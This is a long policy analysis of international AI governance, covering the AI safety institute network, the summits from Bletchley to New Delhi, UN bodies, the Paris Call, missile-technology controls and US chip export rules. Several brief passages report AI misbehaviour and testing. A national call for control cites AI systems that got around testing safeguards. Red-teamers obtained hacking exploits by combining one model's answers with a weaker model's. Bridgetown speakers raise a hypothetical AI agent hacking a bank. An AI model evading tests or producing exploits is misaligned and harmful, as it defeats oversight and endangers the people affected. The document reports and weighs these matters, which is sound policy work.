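Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the change reflected a greater emphasis on rigorous and comparable test methods.

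The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). India and China were not among them. India announced its own safety institute in January 2025, and Chinese organisations formed a similar body the following month. China's absence is poor evidence that self-review alienates states without the technology, because China has frontier companies of its own. India is a better example of such a state, but the network's joint tests give it little reason to join.

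Members have run three main joint exercises. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore then led a test of two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as privacy and violent crime. The testers found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and that the reliability of automated graders also varied by language. The third covered AI agents and the risks of fraud, leaked information and cyberattacks. Members also use these exercises to improve their methods, and have published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

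Kenya took part in the language test, which included Kiswahili. This was useful work that a frontier company might neglect. Anthropic's main tests of harmful requests to Fable 5.1, for example, cover seven languages, none native to sub-Saharan Africa. Kenya can also help write the shared methods and train its own testers.

Membership does not give Kenya access to unreleased models. Llama 3.1 and both models in the language test were open-weight, so anyone could download them, and India or China could have run the same tests without joining. Tests of closed models before release depended on separate agreements between companies and individual governments. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

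Kenya joined anyway. For a small state, training and a part in the discussions may justify the modest burden of membership, as in the invented example earlier. Kenya's membership is evidence that a state will join a body that gives it no way to verify the leaders' models, but not that Kenya finds the arrangement fair.

### One release through the chain

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 went through most of these checks in 2026. The testers saw very different parts of the system.

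| Who | What they could examine |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every version of the model, its training and the company's internal records |
| METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models | Ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee |
| Biology and chemistry experts | Mostly an earlier version that seldom refused requests |
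| Security testers under contract | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on |
| American organisations comparable to the British institute | Mythos 5.1 before release, according to the Financial Times |
| The British institute | No access to Mythos 5.1 before release |
| The EU's cybersecurity agency | The older Mythos 5, from September |
| Other governments | The system card, and Fable 5.1 where it is on sale |

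One outside contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete, working exploit from it alone. The testers did obtain exploits in four sessions by combining Fable's answers with those of a weaker model.

METR studied whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. The model did very well on a task with a clear numerical score but fell short of experts on open-ended research and reasoning. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. This agreed with Anthropic's own judgement, but METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic itself decided that the model had not crossed them.

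Outsiders can check part of the system card. The Indian government, which is outside the network, could buy access to Fable 5.1, repeat many public benchmarks and measure how often the model refuses harmful requests in Hindi, one of the languages Anthropic tested. If refusals were much rarer than Anthropic reported, Indian testers could publish the discrepancy.

Testers could not measure Mythos 5.1's hacking ability through Fable 5.1. When classifiers flag a request as a possible cyberattack, Fable 5.1 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the testers would mostly be measuring the older model. To repeat many of the biological tests, they would also need the version that seldom refuses.

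Anthropic's finding on automated research is even harder to confirm. One of its tests gives the model a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages and asks it to diagnose problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Foreign governments do not have access to either kind of evidence.

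In Norway, which is also outside the network, a research centre at the Simula laboratory examined Anthropic's earlier system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and compared it with four older ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the centre aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were, and did not test the models directly.

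Outside checking has since gone a little further. Before the next release, in November, METR again tested the new Mythos model. METR (2026) discloses that its agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off. That month METR also published a separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information. An outside body can evidently examine some of the evidence behind a company's most sensitive claims. But METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and a foreign government has to rely on METR's account.

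## How have states without frontier AI responded at the summits and the United Nations?

Kenya signed the declarations of the first three AI summits and joined the institute network, though it did not gain access to unreleased models. Few other African governments could have signed all three declarations, because the early hosts invited few countries. The number of countries attending grew about fourfold between 2023 and 2026, but no declaration gave the newcomers a way to check frontier AI. If they signed anyway, they had been absent from the earlier summits more because of exclusion than because of self-review.

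### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). All 28 countries attending and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Ten of the countries were European, counting Turkey, eight were in Asia and the Pacific, and three were in the Middle East. The others were the United States, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The signatories focused on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and left much of the testing to developers, who they said had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

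South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The leaders of ten countries, none of them African or Latin American, and the EU agreed the main declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second statement. China took part but did not sign it. Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time, while Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign.

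France called the third meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and made India co-chair. Delegates came from about 100 countries, and 58 of those countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, along with the EU and the African Union's commission. Seven African states signed, up from three in Seoul. The statement dealt mainly with digital divides, jobs and energy use, and only took note of the earlier safety commitments. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the summit that governance also meant "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", where he said computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. (The Global South is a loose name for developing countries.)

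The United States and Britain, both technology leaders, made headlines in Paris by refusing to sign the summit statement. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and said too little about national security. If both governments meant what they said, they had opposite concerns about the amount of governance.

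India held the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the text as a set of voluntary principles under seven themes, including access to AI.

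The United States and China both endorsed the declaration (Fortune, 2026), although the Trump administration stood out at the summit for opposing centralised regulation (Common Dreams, 2026). The administration could oppose regulation and still endorse the declaration because the text did not commit the United States to anything concrete. Critics called it too generic to protect the public (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026).

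| Summit | Countries attending | Countries signing | Technology leaders that declined | Who checks frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 28 | None | Developers, with some testing by governments |
| Seoul, 2024 | At least 28 | 27 | China | Developers, against their own thresholds, with help from the institutes |
| Paris, 2025 | About 100 | 58 | United States, Britain | No new check |
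| New Delhi, 2026 | About 118 | 86, then 89 | Neither the United States nor China | No new check |

The figure in the Seoul row is for the ministers' statement. The attendance figure for New Delhi comes from The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*.

### Did a longer guest list bring more signatures?

The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. The guest list changed over that time, and the later texts also promised more of what poorer countries wanted and asked less of every signatory. Stronger checks cannot explain the increase.

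Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda help to separate these explanations. All three signed the safety declaration at Bletchley, the broader statement in Seoul and the Paris text on inclusion. They were willing to sign a document on frontier risk that left most of the checking to foreign companies, so the shift from safety to inclusion was not necessary to win them over. However, Britain chose which countries filled the 28 places at Bletchley, and hosts tend to invite governments that are likely to agree, so these three are a favourable sample.

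The share of attending countries that signed the summit text fell from all of them at Bletchley to 58 percent in Paris, then rose to about 73 percent in New Delhi. Some drop was likely once hosts invited a wider range of countries. Three of the 32 countries that left New Delhi without endorsing the text endorsed it soon afterwards, which looks more like slow clearance at home than protest. It is unclear from the numbers whether the rest objected or just didn't respond.

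American influence seems to have mattered less here than it did for military AI. Poland and the three Baltic states signed the Paris statement although the United States refused, but none of the four signed the A Coruña text on military AI a year later. The Paris statement dealt with jobs and digital divides, so signing it did not put their security guarantees at risk.

### The United Nations track

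The best-known evidence of exclusion comes from the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the group looked at who took part in seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries
- the G20's AI principles
- the Council of Europe's drafting of an AI convention
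- a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- a statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the Seoul ministers' statement

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States took part in all seven initiatives, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. Two of the seven were summit texts, so the hosts' short guest lists contributed to the gap.

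If 118 of the UN's 193 members were outside all seven initiatives, 75 belonged to at least one. The New Delhi text had 89 endorsing countries by late February 2026, so at least 14 of them must have been outside all seven, and more if any of the 75 did not endorse it. (About 118 countries also attended New Delhi, but the matching figure is a coincidence.) More than half of the UN's members had still not endorsed the text.

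The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help countries build AI capacity. It did not recommend an inspectorate, but its members thought governments might have to consider an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses existing research, but it can't demand data or models from a company. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and two states abstaining. The other 72 UN member states did not vote. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

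The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. Under the resolution cited in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, governments use the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and share practices. One session covered safe and trustworthy AI. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that when countries agree on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology". Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that he also wanted wider access for the billions of people who can't use AI.

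Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That can't be literally true, because about 118 countries had attended the New Delhi summit five months earlier, leaving about 75 that had not. He may have meant formal talks on governance, or been recalling the advisory body's figure. The Dialogue did bring in many newcomers, but his number overstates how isolated they had been.

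### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks and to back it with independent, credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The measures he proposed included common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not carry out these measures alone.

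He made the same case to the Security Council the next day, arguing that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Independent evaluation of models is much closer to external verification than anything in the four summit declarations.

How much closer depends on who would do the evaluations. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own AI safety institutions, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Under that design, American officials would still evaluate American models for the American public, and Barbados would need its own testers. Gill acknowledged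 that many countries can't test models that others build. Citing the World Bank, he said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents and low-income countries have six.

The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action was mostly about capacity, with an appeal for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest in AI in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

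Gill counted 135 leaders who raised AI during the General Assembly's opening week in 2026, up from three in 2017. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find governments willing to pay for an independent overseer.

### China's proposed organisation

China has offered developing countries a different forum. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China published an action plan at the same time that called for shared infrastructure, help for developing countries and risk testing. The plan did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese models.

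Li's complaint was therefore about who has the technology. China is itself a technology leader, and the plan left Chinese developers under the same kind of domestic supervision as before. A developing country that joined might gain training or cheaper computing power, but it would have to rely on China's assurances that Chinese models are safe, just as it now relies on American assurances about American models.

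Sponsorship of UN resolutions suggests that many states want help building AI capacity. In 2024 more than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on the subject, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus. An American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI had gathered more than 120 co-sponsors a few months earlier and also passed by consensus. Because the UN has only 193 members, at least 67 states must have sponsored both. Developing countries did not have to choose between the two powers, and neither resolution required the power that proposed it to let anyone inspect its models.

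Joining the new organisation would be stronger evidence than sponsoring a resolution, but a government might join for reasons unrelated to self-review, such as the training, good relations with Beijing or dislike of American control of the field.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security began with only six states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. They signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

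Under the Call, developers promise to disclose known risks and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). A company that already chooses its own testers could therefore keep the promise without changing anything. Signatories go further in other passages, where they agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and say they want to make results easier for other regions to use.

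The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version also list "verification". This does not change who does the checking, because the commitments that follow give no outside body a right of access.

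The French campaign group CeSIA objected that the Call was too weak, but other governments still joined. The Dutch list, published a day after the meeting, included Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, and President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government by 23 November. Sierra Leone, which hosts no frontier developer and had stayed out of the military AI texts, endorsed checks that companies could largely arrange for themselves.

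Macron wants acceptance of the principles to become a condition for selling AI. This might let buyers enforce a voluntary promise, though it would work better for the European market than for Sierra Leone's.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly on AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America.

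A channel of this kind could help the two leading countries judge each other's conduct, but other states don't take part in it and haven't been promised access to what is shared. Guterres called it extremely dangerous that two countries and a few companies held most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons. But he was objecting to the concentration of power, which would remain even if the two countries published everything they told each other.

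In the United States, Trump brought together leading AI executives in September, and they signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### What are the governments complaining about?

Speeches about AI often combine several complaints. A government may want a seat in the talks, the computing power to build and use AI, or proof that foreign models are safe. Invitations and processors would meet the first two demands, but proof of safety would require some kind of outside check.

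| Government or group | What it asked for | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| India, Paris 2025 | Access to AI for the Global South | Lack of capacity |
| Barbados, Bridgetown 2026 | A say for small states in the rules that affect them | Exclusion |
| Barbados, Bridgetown 2026 | A way to cut off a foreign model in an emergency | Dependence on the supplier |
| Participants at Bridgetown | Regional pools of processors | Lack of capacity |
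| Norway, Finland and other signatories of their 2026 call | Mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body | Self-review |

The Norwegian and Finnish initiative, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, is the clearest statement about self-review. Its signatories pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards (President of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked for mandatory tests of frontier models (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). At the launch on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, including Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia and the Netherlands (President of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had joined.

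These governments don't think the companies' word is enough, which supports one step in the argument that self-review alienates other states. But they didn't withdraw, and states that want stronger rules often accept a weaker agreement and ask again for more. Norway, Finland and the Netherlands called for mandatory testing in September and signed the much weaker Paris Call in November. Pakistan took the same approach to military AI.

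A country with no frontier developers also gives up little by asking for mandatory tests, because the burden falls on firms elsewhere. The call would be stronger evidence if its signatories offered to help fund the oversight body or agreed to admit testers to any frontier companies they might later host.

Complaints about capacity are more common among poorer governments, but they overlap with complaints about self-review, because a country that can't run its own tests has to trust someone else's. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, she also warned that a state unable to understand or regulate AI can't protect its people.

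The scientific panel's brief on capacity, published the day before the Bridgetown summit, reports that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. With a shared pool of processors and a few trained staff, Barbados could test for these problems in any model on sale there. It could not test unreleased models, so computing power solves only part of the problem of self-review.

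There is little direct evidence of what officials think. In 2024 the advisory body surveyed about 350 experts in 68 countries, and roughly seven in ten were worried that harms from AI would become much more serious or widespread within 18 months. The experts answered for themselves, not for their governments, and the questions were about risks. A useful study would interview the officials who decided whether to sign, including those who left Paris or New Delhi without signing, and ask what they would have accepted instead. Without such a study, speeches are the main evidence of motives, and governments word them partly to please the host.

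In Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a frontier company should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she said. The Paris Call also provides for shutdowns, but developers would carry them out, and only on systems within their control. Barbados wants to be able to act without first proving to the company, or to Washington, that something has gone wrong.

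## Do these mechanisms lock in the leaders' advantage?

Votes and signatures can show whether states resent an arrangement, but they reveal very little about whether it entrenches the leaders. Testing that requires comparing the leaders' advantage with what it would have been without the mechanism, which nobody can observe directly.

A mechanism could entrench the leaders in four ways. Leaders may write the test standards that later entrants have to meet. They may approve their own products and so make deployment look legitimate. Their voluntary promises may postpone binding limits. The same states may also control the supply of the technology and decide who gets to catch up. Supply control has the longest history, and rockets are the best example of how it works from beginning to end.

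### Seven governments and a rocket engine

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in 1987 as a voluntary arrangement between the United States and its six main trading partners. It is not a treaty and has no inspectors. Members agree on a list of rockets and parts, and each decides under its own export laws whether to allow a sale. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) traces it to American alarm over several events, including a South Korean missile test in 1978 and India's launch of its SLV-3 rocket in 1980. India had no part in writing the rules that its launch helped to prompt.

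The strictest category covers rocket engines with a total impulse above 1.1 million newton-seconds. Total impulse is the propellant's mass multiplied by its exhaust speed. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation agreed to buy two upper stages from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make more, for about $120 million. Each stage held 12.5 tonnes of propellant. A hydrogen engine's exhaust speed is about 4,500 metres per second, so each stage's total impulse was roughly 56 million newton-seconds, or about 50 times the limit.

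The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article, blames ISRO for not checking the limit before signing, but notes that no country had put a cryogenic engine in a missile. These engines burn liquefied gases that boil away, so a crew has to fuel them shortly before launch, which is awkward for a weapon. Because the limit was based on power, a satellite launcher rated as a very capable missile.

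Neither India nor Russia belonged to the MTCR, although Russia had agreed to follow its guidelines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire*. American law required sanctions anyway. On 11 May 1992 Washington imposed a two-year ban on licensed exports to ISRO and Glavkosmos, imports from them and government contracts with them. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) adds that Washington might consider a waiver if the two ended their space deal.

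Washington's offer to Russia probably mattered more than the ban. Russia could enter the commercial launch market and join the space station if it dropped its far less valuable contract with India. In July 1993, Russia told India that it could no longer transfer the engine technology. France had already made joining the MTCR a condition of help with such engines, according to a press report from the time that Sikh Heritage Education reproduces.

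In Rajya Sabha's *US Pre-conditions on ISRO* (1994), the Indian government told parliament that the American terms required India to give up importing the technology, assure Russia that it would use the stages only to launch satellites, and adopt export controls consistent with the MTCR. The government answered that the contract already guaranteed civilian use, and objected to "adhoc and discriminatory" controls. MTCR members trusted one another's export decisions but did not accept India's assurances about its own engine.

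### How long the delay lasted

Russia still sold India finished stages without the know-how to build them, and one flew on the first launch of India's GSLV rocket in 2001. India's own version failed in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014. Had Russia kept to the contract, India might have flown home-built stages as early as 2001, so the refusal delayed it by at most about thirteen years. The delay it caused was probably shorter, because Indian engineers would have needed time to absorb the Russian designs and because police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the cryogenic work, in 1994 on spying charges that investigators later found to be false.

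During those years India paid foreign companies, chiefly Europe's Arianespace, to launch its heavier communications satellites. The missile programme suffered much less. India's long-range Agni missiles rely mainly on solid fuel, and the country tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres in 2012, before it had a working cryogenic engine of its own. So although Washington justified the control by the danger of missiles, it mostly delayed a satellite launcher.

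The embargo only partly explains India's success in building its own cryogenic engine, though Indians often say it spurred the country to succeed alone. ISRO had favoured home-grown technology since its early years, and the contract itself would have taught India to build the stages. The refusal meant India took longer to build the same engine, but its engineers learned design as well as manufacture, which probably helped with the larger cryogenic engine they flew in 2017.

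India promised in 2008 to follow the MTCR guidelines as a non-member, around the time the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for it, and joined the MTCR in June 2016. India and Russia could then extend the range of their BrahMos missile, which they had kept just under the MTCR's 300-kilometre threshold. Members admit new countries by consensus, so India can now block Pakistan's admission. The older members had held back a rival for about two decades, then admitted it when refusing no longer achieved much, but the division between members and outsiders remained.

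### The same lever, applied to chips

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, provided the exporter reports the sale. If a Brazilian firm and an American firm's local subsidiary order the same chips for use in São Paulo, only the Brazilian firm's order needs a licence.

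The rule also requires a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that sells significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million points on the regulators' scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 points each.

The US government's stated aim is to stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy. The Commerce Department bureau that grants the licences also says in its press release that its mission includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" (BIS, 2026), so the leader's wish to stay ahead is explicit, at least for this mechanism.

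Singapore responded mildly, saying that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Brazil got no explanation of why it was on the list, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026). The publication suspects the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre.

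The rule is two weeks old, so nobody can yet measure its effects. However, buyers have few alternatives. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has put off selling them abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Washington is also limited in what it can impose. In January 2025 it published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the whole world into tiers. Four months later, amid protests from American industry and allied governments, it announced that it would not enforce the scheme.

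### How much of the lead comes from the controls?

A rival explanation is that America leads because it has more money, chips and researchers. Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution argues this in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. He says American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and that America has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. The laboratories' revenue pays for high salaries, and both the pay and the computing power attract researchers, including many from China.

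The gap is wider at individual sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the power supply of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then use chip sales to estimate what is inside. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. Their range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if their figure for the American site is right. Two other Chinese sites may be as large or slightly larger.

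Money and talent do not explain all of this. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chips to American export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, tries to work out how much the controls matter by estimating American computing capacity as a multiple of what Chinese firms can use.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
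|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent American computing power | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, with no advanced chip sales to China | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2030, strict controls make the gap 3.4 times as wide as looser rules would if China's own production grows slowly, and 1.7 times as wide if it grows fast. Even under the looser rules, the United States keeps a lead of three to five times. The looser scenario still includes some controls, so the comparison understates their effect, but it suggests that the United States would be ahead anyway and that controls affect the size of its lead. A single decision could matter a great deal in the short run. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

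Opponents of strict controls, among them Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, say the controls will only push China to make its own chips sooner. India's experience partly supports this argument, since India did build its own engine after the refusal, but doing so took about twenty years. In AI, where new models replace the best ones within months, a delay even a tenth as long would be a serious handicap.

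### The followers are close behind

Followers trail by much less in models than in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each of the best models whose weights anyone can download, using a common index. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

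The followers' lag behind the leaders has not grown steadily since governments and companies began making safety promises. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November 2026. If self-review were locking in the leaders' advantage in models, the followers should be falling further behind.

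That evidence is incomplete. Raschka counted only models on public sale, and companies may have better ones they haven't released. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag on hacking tests at six to seven months. A firm can also match the leaders' earlier benchmark scores without having the computing power to serve a billion users, so a small gap in models can exist alongside a very large one in business.

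### Who writes the tests?

The MTCR's impulse limit is a clear case of leaders writing a standard that later restricted a latecomer. AI has no equally clear case yet. American intelligence officials run the secret test that determines which models count as powerful, ten members of the institutes' network write shared methods, and each company sets its own thresholds. A developer in Brazil or Indonesia has no say in any of these, but none of them bars it from selling a model.

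The binding laws mostly spare small developers. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's 2025 law applies to models above 10^26, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A newcomer running 1,000 H100 chips at 40 percent of each chip's peak of about 10^15 calculations a second would need around 290 days to reach the EU threshold and nearly eight years to reach California's.

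Rules written for closed models could more plausibly burden followers. Anthropic can screen conversations, restrict a dangerous model to vetted customers or switch it off, because the model runs on computers it controls. Once a company publishes its weights, anyone can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A legal duty to keep such safeguards in place would be costly for Anthropic and impossible to meet for Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. The duty would burden followers most, since the closest ones include the firms that publish weights.

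In the summer of 2026, Washington considered going further by banning open-weight models but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban on safety grounds could have removed some of the leaders' cheapest competitors from the American market. Whatever officials' motives, it would have been the strongest example of this route to entrenchment.

### Does a company's own approval help it?

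The British institute could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, so OpenAI's release of the model is a good test of whether self-approval makes deployment look legitimate. No law required the institute's consent, so OpenAI would have been just as free to release the model without a safety framework. OpenAI's own approval may have reassured customers, but nobody seems to have measured whether they care about it.

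The comparison changes if the alternative is compulsory approval by an outside body. A 30-day hold on closed American models alone would use up almost a third of the 93-day lead over Kimi. If the hold applied to every developer, their order would stay the same. Leaders could therefore fairly object to a strict rule that applies only to them, but would have much less reason to object to one that applies to everyone.

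Developers outside the leading group can also gain prestige from signing safety promises. Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI and could cite them to customers in the same way.

### Do voluntary promises postpone binding ones?

In 2015, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted a weak declaration in place of a stronger amendment proposed by Switzerland, sparing the owners of old reactors a costly new duty.

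Yet the amendment would probably have failed even without the declaration, because the United States and Russia opposed it. The EU had already written a similar safety objective into its law in 2014, so the declaration did not distract the governments that most wanted a binding rule. Similarly, the consensus rule explains the delay on autonomous weapons better than national reviews do.

In some places, voluntary AI commitments have instead been followed by binding law. Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and a year later California required large developers to publish them. Lawmakers could copy an existing practice, which firms could hardly call unworkable. This is the stepping stone to binding law that Abbott and Snidal describe. The drawback is that the law adopted a format in which each company sets its own thresholds. If voluntary promises entrench anyone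 in AI, they probably do it by shaping the binding rules that follow.

### Would stricter demands drive the leaders out?

Defenders of self-review make the serious counterargument that if governments insist on inspections, the leaders will refuse to take part, leaving the world with no restraint at all. The strength of this argument depends on which restraints would remain if the leaders refused.

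In the invented example at the start, inspection had a 0.8 chance of producing restraint and self-review had a 0.2 chance. The leader accepts inspectors with probability p. If a refusal ends all restraint, demanding inspection improves the chance of restraint only when 0.8p > 0.2, so p must exceed one quarter. If a refusal leaves the old self-review in place, the chance of restraint is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is above 0.2 for any p greater than zero. The only losses from making the demand are then time and goodwill.

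The cases mostly fit the second assumption. The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001 but stayed in the convention. In November 2026, the United States and Russia weakened the mandate on autonomous weapons without leaving the talks. American weapons reviews began before any of these negotiations and do not depend on them.

The best evidence for the defenders is the A Coruña text on military AI, which was more detailed than earlier versions and which the United States and China both declined to endorse. But the American administration had changed since the United States endorsed the earlier versions, so the detail may not have been the reason. Companies do sometimes hold products back from strict markets. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would not offer a new kind of Llama model in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Still, most American developers have accepted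 European law to sell in Europe, which is a reason to attach checks to something the leaders want, such as market access.

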